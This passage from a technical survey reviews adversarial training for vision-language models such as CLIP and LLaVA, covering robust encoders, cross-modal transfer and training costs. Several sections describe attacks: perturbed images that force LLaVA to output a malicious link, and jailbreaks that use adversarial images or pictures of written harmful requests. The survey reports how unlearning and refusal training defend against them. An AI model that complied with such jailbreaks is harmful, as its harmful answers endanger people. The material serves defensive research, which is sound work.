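In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) identify two weaknesses in TeCoA. Its loss includes only the classes of the training set, usually ImageNet, so training can distort the embeddings of everything else. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length. Doubling every number in an embedding leaves the loss unchanged, but it would give a very different input to a larger model that uses CLIP's raw output.

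Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), needs neither text nor labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, and minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

The attacker perturbs the image's pixels to move the encoder's embedding away from its clean value, as Hussain and colleagues did with audio, and the encoder is trained to keep the two embeddings close. Although the loss compares embeddings, the perturbation enters at the pixels, so the encoder cannot lower the loss by moving its fragile computations to layers before the perturbation.

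Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small distance between embeddings preserves the similarity to every text:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2.$$

They state this for clean images, but the same argument applies to attacked ones. If the original embedding has length 10 and the attacked one lies 0.5 away, no cosine changes by more than 0.1. That may still change which sentence is chosen. If the right sentence has a cosine of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.25, the distance must stay below 0.125 to guarantee the right answer.

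Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods for two epochs on ImageNet with ten PGD steps, then tested them on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. Accuracy in percent was:

| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 2/255 | Other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
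| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE's main advantage is its clean accuracy, which was about 7 points higher than TeCoA's on the datasets outside ImageNet. On those datasets, FARE was about as robust as TeCoA when both were trained with the larger perturbation budget, but less robust under the stronger attack when both were trained with the smaller one. TeCoA did better on ImageNet because it was trained on ImageNet's labels.

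### A robust encoder inside a larger model

LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, passes CLIP's image features to a large language model. Because FARE's embeddings stay close to the original ones, an engineer can replace CLIP's image encoder with the FARE version without retraining anything else. The image branch changes while the part that combines image and text stays fixed, which is the reverse of training only the fusion layers.

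Schlarmann and colleagues tested the swap with attacks that try to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as a link to a malicious website. With the original CLIP, the attack succeeded on all 150 combinations of image and target sentence, even with perturbations limited to 2/255. With TeCoA or FARE encoders trained at 4/255, it never succeeded at either 2/255 or 4/255. The attack ran for 10,000 steps. It was much less effective with 500, so a shorter test would have exaggerated the robustness of every model.

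Models that share an encoder also share its weaknesses. Schlarmann and colleagues computed perturbed images on OpenFlamingo and showed them to LLaVA, which has a different language component but the same CLIP encoder. LLaVA's captions scored 25.5 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions (higher is better). With a FARE encoder, LLaVA scored 108.8 on the same images.

Robust encoders also helped against *jailbreaks*, attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests. With the original CLIP encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests without an attack, 24 with an adversarial image at a budget of 16/255, and 36 at 64/255. With FARE, it complied with 13, 15 and 23. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

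### Adversarial pretraining at web scale

Fine-tuning on ImageNet may limit what an encoder can learn about attacks on other kinds of image. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) therefore ran adversarial training from the start of CLIP's pretraining. They trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of web images and captions, using equal parts original and synthetic captions. The text encoder first learned from clean data and then stayed frozen. For each batch, the attacker perturbed the images to match the wrong captions, and the image encoder learned to restore the right matches.

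To make this affordable, the training began with small images and few attack steps:

| Stage | Image width in pixels | PGD steps | Budget | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The resulting encoder, ΔCLIP, classified 74.8 percent of clean ImageNet photographs correctly and 60.0 percent under attack at 4/255. Under the same attack, TeCoA scored 42.5 percent and FARE 35.4. The gap was much wider on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, where ΔCLIP scored 88.0 percent under attack and FARE 12.7. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned encoders had overfitted to ImageNet. But ΔCLIP did worse than FARE on satellite images, with 5.0 percent against 11.1, so web data did not help on every dataset.

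The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial pretraining. ΔCLIP is larger than the TeCoA and FARE encoders, takes larger images as input and was trained on different data. It was also trained with a captioning loss, which improved both clean accuracy and robustness in early experiments. Fine-tuning an ordinary CLIP of the same size with FARE on web images would show how much it matters to start adversarial training during pretraining.

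### Attacking the image during instruction tuning

Wang, Xie and colleagues then added a second round of adversarial training inside LLaVA, during *instruction tuning*, which teaches the model to answer questions about images by predicting each next word of a correct answer. PGD perturbs the image to make these predictions wrong, while the question and the earlier words of the answer stay clean. This is per-branch training on the image, and it updates the language model and, at a twentieth of the learning rate, the image encoder.

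The second round depended on the first. Starting from a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, adversarial instruction tuning made the model collapse. With ΔCLIP, it improved robustness, especially to large perturbations. The table shows accuracy on VQA in percent and CIDEr scores for captions of COCO, a set of everyday photographs:

| Image encoder and tuning | VQA, clean | VQA, 4/255 | VQA, 8/255 | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 |
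|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| TeCoA | 61.8 | 31.3 | 22.4 | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 |
| FARE | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 |
| ΔCLIP, tuned on attacks at 4/255 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 |
| ΔCLIP, tuned on attacks at 8/255 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 |

Most of the improvement over FARE came from the encoder. Tuning on the stronger attacks added 11.3 points on VQA at 8/255 but lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points. The paper's claim of "little-to-no cost" on clean data therefore fits the first two ΔCLIP models better than the third.

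A low attack success rate can also hide a loss of usefulness. When an attack tries to force an exact sentence, any other output counts as a successful defence, even one unrelated to the picture. At a budget of 16/255, these attacks succeeded in 26.7 percent of cases with TeCoA, 65.0 percent with FARE and 3.3 percent with the most robust ΔCLIP model. At 4/255, where neither TeCoA nor FARE ever produced the attacker's sentence, TeCoA's captions nevertheless scored 65.2, compared with 80.4 for FARE. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that the TeCoA version tends to write captions without much regard to the image. A model that neglects an input source resists attacks on it without having learned to process that source more reliably.

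The perturbations that worked against the most robust models also looked different, and at 16/255 some contained written fragments of the target sentence. The attacker apparently had to add text the model could read, rather than noise people would not notice.

### Fine-tuning methods since 2025

Researchers have continued to refine the fine-tuning approach, which takes less compute, mainly to preserve what CLIP had already learned. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) groups the methods by what they keep close to the original model. FARE matches the original model's features. PMG-AFT adds a loss that keeps the predicted probabilities close to the original model's, much like the last term in VILLA's loss. AdvFLYP does both while training on images and captions from the web instead of labelled photographs. The paper's own method,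 TRAG, limits how far features may drift and adjusts that limit for each image based on how the frozen text encoder responds.

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) still uses the test that Schlarmann and colleagues introduced, putting each robust encoder into LLaVA and evaluating its captions and answers under attack.

Robustness to computed perturbations does not carry over to unusual but natural images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on classification, segmentation and question answering with naturally difficult inputs. Robust versions of CLIP did worse than the original in most cases. Adversarial training with a contrastive loss helped in some of these tests but often worsened results elsewhere. A robust encoder may therefore be the worse choice when rare objects or odd viewpoints are expected more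 often than attacks.

### Attacks on both sources and on the language model's inputs

The encoders described so far were trained only on image attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues limit their claims to image attacks, and Wang, Xie and colleagues leave text attacks for future work. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* tests CLIP against 100-step PGD on the image, BERT-Attack on the text, and both together. Training on such combined attacks would be a form of joint training and would add a word search to every image attack. The ALBEF example shows that separately chosen changes to image and text can cancel each other out, which risks leaving the network with an easy training example.

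Perturbing the embeddings that enter the language model would avoid the word search. LLaVA converts image features into vectors of the same kind as word embeddings, so one attack algorithm could perturb either source at the language model's input. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar approach that perturbs embeddings to improve the adversarial robustness of text-only models such as BERT. For LLaVA, this latent-space training would resemble VILLA, but with perturbations large enough to represent real attacks.

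The size of those perturbations would have to be based on measurements. Suppose an attack on the pixels can shift the image vectors by 5 units, and latent-space training makes the language model robust to shifts of up to 2. The attack may still succeed. If FARE first reduces the largest possible shift to 1.5, the language model is robust to all the shifts the attack can cause, although neither method would be enough alone. Text has no equivalent of FARE's reduction, because replacing a word always moves its embedding the full distance to another word's embedding. A useful test would therefore run PGD on the pixels and a separate search over word replacements, and report the two results side by side.

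## Whether robustness on one source protects the others

Adversarial training on one source can make a fusion network more or less robust to attacks on another, an effect called *cross-source transfer*. Transfer was mostly negative for camera–lidar detectors. Wang and colleagues found that training on attacks on one sensor usually made the detector more vulnerable to attacks on the other. The clearest positive transfer comes from language models that also accept images, where training on text alone can stop many harmful answers to requests that include a picture. However, those models learn to refuse requests rather than to tolerate small perturbations, for which the evidence of positive transfer is weak.

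### The transfer table and its controls

Let $S_j$ be a network's accuracy under attacks on source $j$. The transfer table has a row for each source attacked in training and a column for each source attacked in testing, with the entries

$$T_{ij} = S_j(\text{trained on attacks on } i) - S_j(\text{undefended}).$$

The diagonal entries show how much training against attacks on a source improves robustness to those attacks, and the other entries show how the training affects robustness to attacks on other sources. A positive entry in the camera row and lidar column means that training against camera attacks also made the detector more robust to lidar attacks, and a negative entry means it made the detector less robust to them. A zero may mean that the training had no effect on robustness to attacks on the other source, or that the attack reduces both networks to zero accuracy, which hides any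 difference between them.

The table should include a column for clean accuracy, since a general loss of accuracy lowers every column even if the network has become no more sensitive to attacks. It should also include a row for a network given the same amount of additional training on clean data. Adversarial training usually includes more training on the test task, which can raise accuracy under attack by itself.

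Each column must use the same perturbation budget in every row so that its entries can be compared. Entries in different columns are not comparable because each source's budget has its own units. The tester also has to compute new attacks against each trained network, since perturbations computed against the undefended network may not work on it.

Many experiments don't train a network on attacks against one source and then test it on attacks against another, which is needed to measure whether robustness transfers. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, for example, tests attacks on single sources, but its main method trains on attacks on all of them, so its results cannot separate transfer from direct training.

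### Negative transfer in the linear model

In Kim and Ghosh's linear model, negative transfer can arise without any loss of clean accuracy. The following calculation, worked out here, uses their formulas. As before, the squared norms are 1 and 4 for the private components and 9 for the shared one, and source 1 carries a fraction $t$ of the shared weight. The losses are $1+9t^2$ with noise in source 1 and $4+9(1-t)^2$ with noise in source 2.

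The undefended model is the standard least-squares solution, which splits the shared weight evenly and has losses of 3.25 and 6.25. Training only against noise in source 2 minimises $4+9(1-t)^2$. The minimum is at $t=1$, so all the shared weight moves to source 1. The loss for source 2 falls from 6.25 to 4, and the loss for source 1 rises from 3.25 to 10. Training only against noise in source 1 has the opposite effect:

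| Model trained against | Loss, noise in source 1 | Loss, noise in source 2 | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | 3.25 | 6.25 | 0 |
| noise in source 1 | 1 (−2.25) | 13 (+6.75) | 0 |
| noise in source 2 | 10 (+6.75) | 4 (−2.25) | 0 |

The numbers in brackets are changes from the undefended model. Since these are losses, a rise means less robustness.

If $s$ is the squared norm of the shared component, the protected source's loss falls by $s/4$ and the other source's loss rises by $3s/4$, three times as much, whatever the private components are. Both changes are zero if the sources share nothing. The overlap that should let one source stand in for the other therefore also makes negative transfer possible.

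Under attacks bounded in the maximum norm, the gain in robustness on one source equals the loss on another. In the earlier example with L1 norms of 1, 1 and 4, training on source 2 alone reduces the damage from attacks on source 2 by $2\varepsilon$ and increases the damage from attacks on source 1 by the same amount.

The size of the transfer also depends on where the shared weight starts. If it is all on source 1, training against noise in source 2 changes nothing. If it is all on source 2, the same training raises the loss under noise in source 1 from 1 to 10 and lowers the loss under noise in source 2 from 13 to 4.

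### Why transfer might be positive

The linear model cannot produce positive transfer because its features are fixed and training can only move weight between sources. A deep network has two other possibilities.

One reason adversarial training on one source might protect another is that the sources share the layers after the fusion point. If training against camera attacks makes those layers insensitive to a sudden jump in a few features, they may also be insensitive to a similar jump caused by a lidar attack. This requires the two attacks to disturb the shared layers in similar ways, which is more likely when the camera and lidar branches produce similar features.

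The other is a common embedding space, such as CLIP's. If an image's cosine similarity to the right sentence is 0.05 higher than to a wrong one, an attacker has to overcome this gap by changing either the image or the text. Training that widens the gap to 0.15 would make both attacks harder, even if it used only attacked images, as long as the encoders did not become more sensitive to changes in their inputs.

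*Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* describes image and text features as lying far apart in CLIP's common space, and says attacks greatly increase the misalignment. A network could therefore learn to tolerate shifts in the region where image embeddings lie without learning anything about the region for text embeddings.

### Image and text attacks on CLIP

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* has a nearly complete transfer table for CLIP. Its method, MMCoA (multimodal contrastive adversarial training), fine-tunes both encoders with the sum of two losses. One matches attacked images to clean sentences, and the other matches clean images to attacked sentences. The method therefore minimises the average single-source loss, although its name suggests joint training. The researchers decided against matching attacked images to attacked sentences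 because neither would give useful guidance.

The image attack may change each pixel by up to 1/255. It uses ten PGD steps in training and 100 in testing. The text attack may change one token (a word or part of a word) and chooses from ten candidates. The two budgets are separate, as the table requires. The results below, in percent, come from networks fine-tuned and tested on the same dataset. CIFAR100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

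| Fine-tuning | CIFAR100, image attacked | CIFAR100, text attacked | CIFAR100, clean | ImageNet, image attacked | ImageNet, text attacked | ImageNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.6 | 37.2 | 62.3 | 0.8 | 13.7 | 59.2 |
| clean data | 6.5 | 62.3 | 85.2 | 3.9 | 17.6 | 64.6 |
| image attacks (TeCoA) | 60.7 | 57.0 | 80.0 | 41.5 | 15.8 | 63.3 |
| text attacks | 9.9 | 83.0 | 83.7 | 3.1 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
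| both (MMCoA) | 59.5 | 75.4 | 81.5 | 46.6 | 41.3 | 67.8 |

On all four datasets, CLIP was 1.8 to 5.3 points less accurate under text attacks after image training than after fine-tuning on clean data. Image training seems to help only when compared with the original CLIP. In that comparison, it raised accuracy under text attacks on CIFAR100 (by 20 points), ImageNet (by 2 points), CIFAR10 and TinyImageNet.

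Most of this apparent harm disappears after accounting for clean accuracy. On CIFAR100, the text attack lowered the clean-trained network's accuracy by 22.9 points and the image-trained network's by 23.1. On ImageNet, the drops were 47.0 and 47.5 points. The image-trained network lost slightly more accuracy than the clean-trained one on CIFAR10 and less on TinyImageNet. So image training seems to have had almost no effect on sensitivity to text attacks, though the same data could support a claim of positive or negative transfer, depending on the comparison.

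Training on text attacks alone did little to protect the image side. Accuracy under image attacks stayed below 10 percent on three of the datasets, low enough to hide small effects. CIFAR10 was the exception. Fine-tuning on clean data raised its accuracy under image attacks from 9.3 to 63.9 percent, while training on text attacks raised it to only 28.9 percent. On the other datasets, fine-tuning on clean data made almost no difference. Perhaps the network became so confident on CIFAR10, an easy task, that its gradients no longer guided the attack well, which could be tested with a gradient-free attack.

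Adding text attacks to adversarial training on images raised accuracy under image attacks by about 5 points on both TinyImageNet and ImageNet, but lowered it by about a point or less on the two CIFAR datasets. Clean accuracy also rose, by 9.9 points on TinyImageNet and 4.5 on ImageNet, so the text attacks may have helped mainly by improving the network in general. An ablation in the same paper suggests larger gains, such as a rise from 22.1 to 54.0 percent on TinyImageNet. But the ablation's image-only network was much weaker than TeCoA, which the researchers had tuned separately, so part of that gain reflects a poor baseline.

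In the other direction, adding image attacks to text training lowered accuracy under text attacks by 7.7 points on CIFAR100 and 9.4 on ImageNet. Lost clean accuracy cannot explain the ImageNet result, since clean accuracy rose by 16 points. The researchers infer that matching attacked images to clean sentences weakens the defence against text attacks. That is plausible, but the combined method also gives the text loss only half the weight, so training puts less emphasis on text attacks. Replacing the attacked images with clean ones at the same weight would separate the two causes.

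The text results also support a narrower conclusion than the image results. Every class has one sentence of the form "This is a photo of a cat", and the attack mostly replaces the class name. The changed sentence may no longer describe the picture. If so, a network that still gives the original answer has learned to associate another word with the class. A network can learn this for a fixed list of sentences without becoming robust to new ones. When the researchers trained on ImageNet and tested on it and 14 other datasets, image training never beat the original CLIP's average under text attacks, and no method improved on it significantly.

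Results under the paper's combined attack can't replace separate results for image and text attacks. The attack computes the image and text changes independently, so they can work against each other, as in the ALBEF example. The network trained on text attacks scored 3.1 percent on ImageNet under image attacks, but 8.0 percent when the attacker changed the text as well. A defence evaluated only under this combined attack could look more robust than it is. *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships* also trains on perturbations of both image and text, for tasks where one picture may have several valid descriptions.

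### One encoder frozen, the other retrained

A small experiment on hateful memes tests transfer more directly, but its results conflict. *Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* retrains one of CLIP's encoders on attacks while the other stays frozen. The network must decide whether a picture with a caption is hateful. Its F1 score combines the share of flagged memes that are hateful with the share of hateful memes that it flags. The original network scored 75.0 on clean memes and 61.1 when PGD perturbed both image and text.

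The experiment leaves open whether retraining only the image encoder also protects against attacks on the text. With PGD attacks on the image, the score was 71.7, and it was 71.8 when the text was perturbed too, which looks like positive transfer. With the one-step attack FGSM, however, perturbing the text as well lowered the score from 70.1 to 62.1. PGD is the stronger attack, so it should not be easier to withstand than FGSM. The experiment also has no control with clean fine-tuning, and it never attacks the text alone after image training, which would settle the question.

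The abstract's conclusions are stronger than the reported results support. It calls the image side consistently weaker, but PGD lowered F1 to 62.3 whichever source was attacked. It also states that only retraining both encoders restores performance completely, but the network with both retrained scored 71.4 under PGD attacks on both sources, slightly less than the network with only its image encoder retrained.

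### RLBind: four streams, each trained directly

When several sources become more robust at once, it is easy to mistake this for transfer between them. *RLBind* (Lu, 2025) fine-tunes LanguageBind, a set of encoders that map images, sound, thermal pictures and video into a text encoder's embedding space. The first stage applies FARE, which keeps attacked embeddings close to the original ones. The second stage compares the clean and attacked embeddings with the text embedding of every class and penalises differences between the two sets of similarity scores. It also trains the encoder to classify both clean and attacked inputs correctly.

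Accuracy in percent, on clean inputs and under attacks with a budget of 2/255, was:

| Stream | Original, clean | Original, attacked | Stage 1, clean | Stage 1, attacked | Stage 2, clean | Stage 2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| image | 74.1 | 9.1 | 70.6 | 42.5 | 75.4 | 56.8 |
| sound | 94.8 | 19.5 | 88.3 | 38.5 | 88.5 | 41.3 |
| thermal | 81.7 | 23.9 | 68.6 | 48.7 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| video | 42.7 | 1.2 | 39.6 | 18.5 | 45.3 | 31.6 |

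The first stage trains every encoder except the text encoder, which stays locked throughout, although the abstract describes this stage as strengthening the visual encoder. All four gains, including the one for sound, therefore come from training each stream on attacks on that stream, not from robustness carried over from images. Lu reports no test in which one encoder is trained and a different stream is attacked.

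If the encoders are separate, the result of such a test would be known in advance. LanguageBind classifies a sound by comparing its embedding with text embeddings, without using the image encoder. Changing only the image encoder therefore leaves every prediction about sound unchanged, so the transfer is zero. It could be non-zero if the encoders shared weights, or if another network combined the image and sound embeddings into one prediction. "Cross-modal alignment" in the paper's title refers to the comparison with text, which doesn't by itself transfer robustness from one stream to another.

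The thermal result also needs checking. Accuracy after the second stage was exactly 90.0 percent on clean images and under attacks of both 2/255 and 4/255. Lu sampled at most ten examples per class for the second stage, so the set may have been very small. The attack may also have failed, since the perturbation never changed an answer.

### Text-only safety training and requests with images

The strongest evidence of positive transfer concerns a different kind of robustness, the refusal of harmful requests. A language model that accepts images should refuse to give bomb-making instructions whether the request arrives as text, as a photograph with a question, or as a picture of the written request. The attacker here can use any input but needs a harmful answer, whereas in a small-perturbation attack the attacker can change the input only slightly but any wrong answer will do. A model can learn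 to avoid harmful answers whatever the input, but it can't avoid wrong answers in the same way, because an answer that is wrong for one picture is right for another.

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested whether safety training on text alone would carry over to images. They used *unlearning*, which trains a model away from unwanted outputs. Their loss is

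$$-0.5\,L(x_h,y_h) + L(x_h,y_r) + \mathrm{KL}\big(f_0(x_n)\,\|\,f(x_n)\big).$$

The first term makes the harmful answer $y_h$ to a harmful request $x_h$ less likely, and the second makes a refusal $y_r$ more likely. The third keeps the model $f$ close to the original $f_0$ on normal inputs $x_n$. Training changed only the language model, while the image encoder and the layer that converts its features into the language model's input stayed frozen.

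The table shows the percentage of attacks on LLaVA-1.5 that succeeded, according to Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. *Jailbreak in Pieces* pairs perturbed images with harmless-looking text, and *miniJailBreakV* collects attacks from several sources. *FigStep* contains images of harmful requests written as text.

| Safety training | Text requests | *Jailbreak in Pieces* | *miniJailBreakV* |
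|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 |
| unlearning on text | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| unlearning on *FigStep* | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| refusal training on *FigStep* | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 |
| refusal training on varied image attacks | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 |

Text-only unlearning reduced the success of both image attacks by at least 90 percent, and LLaVA-1.6 showed the same pattern. The model still answered ordinary questions about pictures about as accurately as before (68.5 percent, compared with 68.2). Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the transfer to the shared language model, through which all inputs pass before the model writes an answer.

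Chakraborty and colleagues also conclude that unlearning on image data has no added benefit, but their comparison doesn't separate the type of data from its variety. *FigStep* is small and contains only one kind of attack. Refusal training on varied image attacks worked almost as well as text unlearning on *Jailbreak in Pieces*, and they acknowledge that coverage matters more than whether the data include images. The attacks also came from existing datasets, and an attacker who optimised new images against the unlearned model might succeed more often.

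### Replies from 2024 to 2026

Safety training that a language model received before it was connected to an image encoder carries over to images much less well. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected 20,531 toxic images and generated a caption with roughly the same meaning for each. They asked three models to describe the toxic content and measured how often the answer was not toxic. For guns, LLaVA-1.6 gave non-toxic answers to 51.9 percent of the captions and 2.0 percent of the images. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the figures were 86.9 and 5.7 percent.

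Xu, Pang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between image and text features inside the shared language model. They located the layers where words such as "sorry" first gain the most probability and found that blocking attention to toxic words there disrupted refusal more than blocking it elsewhere. At those layers, an image's features differed too much from its caption's to trigger a refusal. They then trained the connection between the image encoder and the language model, using retrieved text as a guide. This brought the features closer together and transferred refusal to images without any safety training on images.

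This does not contradict the unlearning result. Unlearning discouraged the harmful answers themselves, whereas the inherited safety training depended on recognising a harmful input. The tests also differ, since one checks whether a model refuses to describe a photograph of a cigarette and the other checks whether it refuses to explain how to smuggle drugs.

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) repeated the unlearning experiment in both directions on three models that connect images to language in different ways. In the paper's leading example, attacks with harmful images succeeded only 0.4 percent of the time after text unlearning. After image unlearning on LLaVA-1.5, attacks with harmful text still succeeded 13.9 percent of the time. The strength of transfer depended heavily on how the model fused the two sources.

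Even the strong direction of transfer failed when the attacker wrote the request into a picture. These attacks recovered up to 58 to 69 percent of the harmful behaviour that unlearning had suppressed. Balaji and colleagues therefore suspect that unlearning mostly changes when a model refuses and leaves the harmful knowledge in place. Their method, CrossInf, uses a small set of examples from the other source to find the blocks of layers that most affect transfer, and concentrates unlearning there. It lowered the success rate of harmful text after image unlearning from 13.9 to 1.4 percent.

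*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why text training transfers only partly. The study tested ten newer models on harmful and harmless images paired with different questions. When the written question was harmful, five of the ten models refused over 90 percent of the time in every condition, with or without a picture. To test the image's influence, the researchers used a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity shown. Refusal then ranged from 10 to 93 percent for harmful pictures and from 62 to 100 percent for pictures of harmful text. These models apparently read the text in the image and treat it much like a typed request. Balaji and colleagues' older models did worse on pictures of harmful text, though they had undergone a different kind of safety training.

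Li, Zhang and colleagues then looked for individual neurons that cause refusal. They replaced each candidate neuron's activity with its average on safe requests and measured how much less likely the model became to refuse. For text, they found an average of 88 such neurons per model, and switching them off lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points. For images, they found at most nine, and switching those off had no consistent effect. Safety training on text may therefore strengthen a compact mechanism that harmful images don't reliably activate.

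Other work also finds that safety training on text carries over only partly to images. *Text2VLM* (2025) converts text-only safety tests into combined image and text prompts and finds that models refuse the converted versions less often, especially for medical requests. Two other papers improve this transfer. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) studies requests whose wording is harmless until the picture reveals the danger. It extracts the internal signal that openly harmful text produces and adds it when the model processes such requests. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) extends refusal from text to images while preserving performance on harmless inputs.

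### Where each sign has appeared

Positive transfer is best established where training changes layers that both sources use and the aim is to prevent a particular kind of output. For small perturbations, harm to the other source is better documented than protection:

| Network | Training | Test | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear fusion model | noise in one source | noise in the other | negative if the sources share information and the trained source carries some of its weight |
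| camera–lidar detectors | perturbations of one sensor | perturbations of the other | mostly negative |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on the test dataset | image perturbations | replaced words | positive against the original model, near zero after controls |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on the test dataset | text attacks added to image attacks | image perturbations | positive on TinyImageNet and ImageNet, along with higher clean accuracy |
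| separate encoders with a frozen text encoder | one stream | a different stream | zero by construction |
| language model with an image encoder | text-only unlearning | harmful requests with images | strongly positive, but weak against pictures of written requests |
| language model with an image encoder | image-only unlearning | harmful text | positive but weaker, and dependent on the fusion design |

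## Compute and clean-accuracy costs

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on clean data. With three sources and a ten-step attack, each weight update takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training in alternating or joint training, and about 31 times as much in worst-source training. One-step attacks reduce these factors to 2 and 4, but a network trained on them can have no resistance to stronger attacks. The effect on clean accuracy is harder to predict, and in the fusion studies it ranged from a loss of 22 points to a slight gain.

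### Passes per weight update

Ordinary training needs one forward and backward pass through the whole network for each weight update. An attack with $n$ gradient steps adds $n$ passes, because a gradient for the input takes about as much computation as a gradient for the weights (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Training for Free!*). Worst-source training repeats the attack for each of the $k$ sources. Yang and colleagues also attack every source, then update the weights on the clean example and all $k$ attacked ones.

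| Training | Passes per update | Three sources, ten steps | Three sources, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| per-branch, alternating or joint | $n+1$ | 11 | 2 |
| worst-source | $kn+1$ | 31 | 4 |
| sum of clean and single-source losses | $kn+k+1$ | 34 | 7 |

Worst-source training also compares the $k$ attacked losses, which takes $k-1$ additional forward passes. A forward pass typically takes about a third as long as a full pass, so with three sources the comparison adds less than one full pass. In Kim and Ghosh's schedules, every second batch is clean, which lowers the average number of passes per update from 11 and 31 to 6 and 16.

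Measured times roughly agree with these counts. Shafahi and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR10 in 780 minutes without attacks. Training on seven-step PGD attacks took 5,418 minutes, 6.9 times as long, compared with the 8 times expected from the count. Croce and Hein's training with a random choice among three kinds of attack took about a third as long as maximum training, close to the predicted ratio of 11 to 31.

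The counts leave out any work done before the data enter the network. Wang and colleagues computed their lidar depth maps once, in advance, for ordinary training. During a lidar attack, the points move at every step, so the program has to project them and fill the gaps between them each time.

### Storing the features of clean branches

In middle and late fusion networks, a single-source attack changes the output of only one branch, so the program can compute the other branches' features once and rerun only the attacked branch and the fusion layers at each attack step. If all $k$ branches need the same amount of computation and the fusion layers need very little, an attack step takes about $1/k$ of a full pass. With three sources and ten steps, alternating training then takes $10/3+1$, or about 4.3 passes per update. Worst-source training takes $30/3+1=11$, the same as joint training, which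 can't reuse features because it attacks every branch. This largely removes the main argument against worst-source training in such networks, which is the amount of computation it needs.

The savings in a real network depend on the size of its fusion layers. If computation were proportional to the number of weights, each attack step would take 36 percent of a full pass in Yang and colleagues' KITTI detector, which has small fusion layers, and 77 percent in their kitchen-video network, which has much larger ones. The true savings are probably greater, because the branches are convolutional and apply each weight at many places in the image. Early-fusion networks save no computation this way, and networks whose branches exchange information save less.

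Training only the fusion layers reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of trained weights. The program no longer computes or stores weight gradients for the branches, but every attack step still needs a gradient through the attacked branch. Yang and colleagues trained the fusion layers of the KITTI detector on attacks for about 20 epochs. At 34 passes per update, that equals about 680 epochs of ordinary training, more than the roughly 500 epochs they spent training the branches. Storing features during each attack would reduce this to below 300. Because the branches never change, the program could in principle store clean features throughout training, but Yang and colleagues randomly flip and shift the images, which changes the features each time.

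### "Free" training: one gradient for two purposes

Shafahi and colleagues' method avoids the extra passes by using each backward pass twice. Adapted to an attack on source $i$, it works like this:

```
d = 0
for each batch (x_1, ..., x_k, y):
    repeat m times:
        run one forward and backward pass with x_i + d
        change the weights using the gradient for the weights
        d = d + eps_i * sign(gradient for source i)
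        clip d to the budget
```

The perturbation gets $m$ steps on each batch, and the weights change after every one of them. To keep the total number of updates the same, the program goes through the dataset only $1/m$ as often. The perturbation also carries over to the next batch. On CIFAR10, with a budget of 8/255 and a 20-step PGD test, the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Minutes |
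|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 95.01 | 0.00 | 780 |
| free, $m=2$ | 91.45 | 33.92 | 816 |
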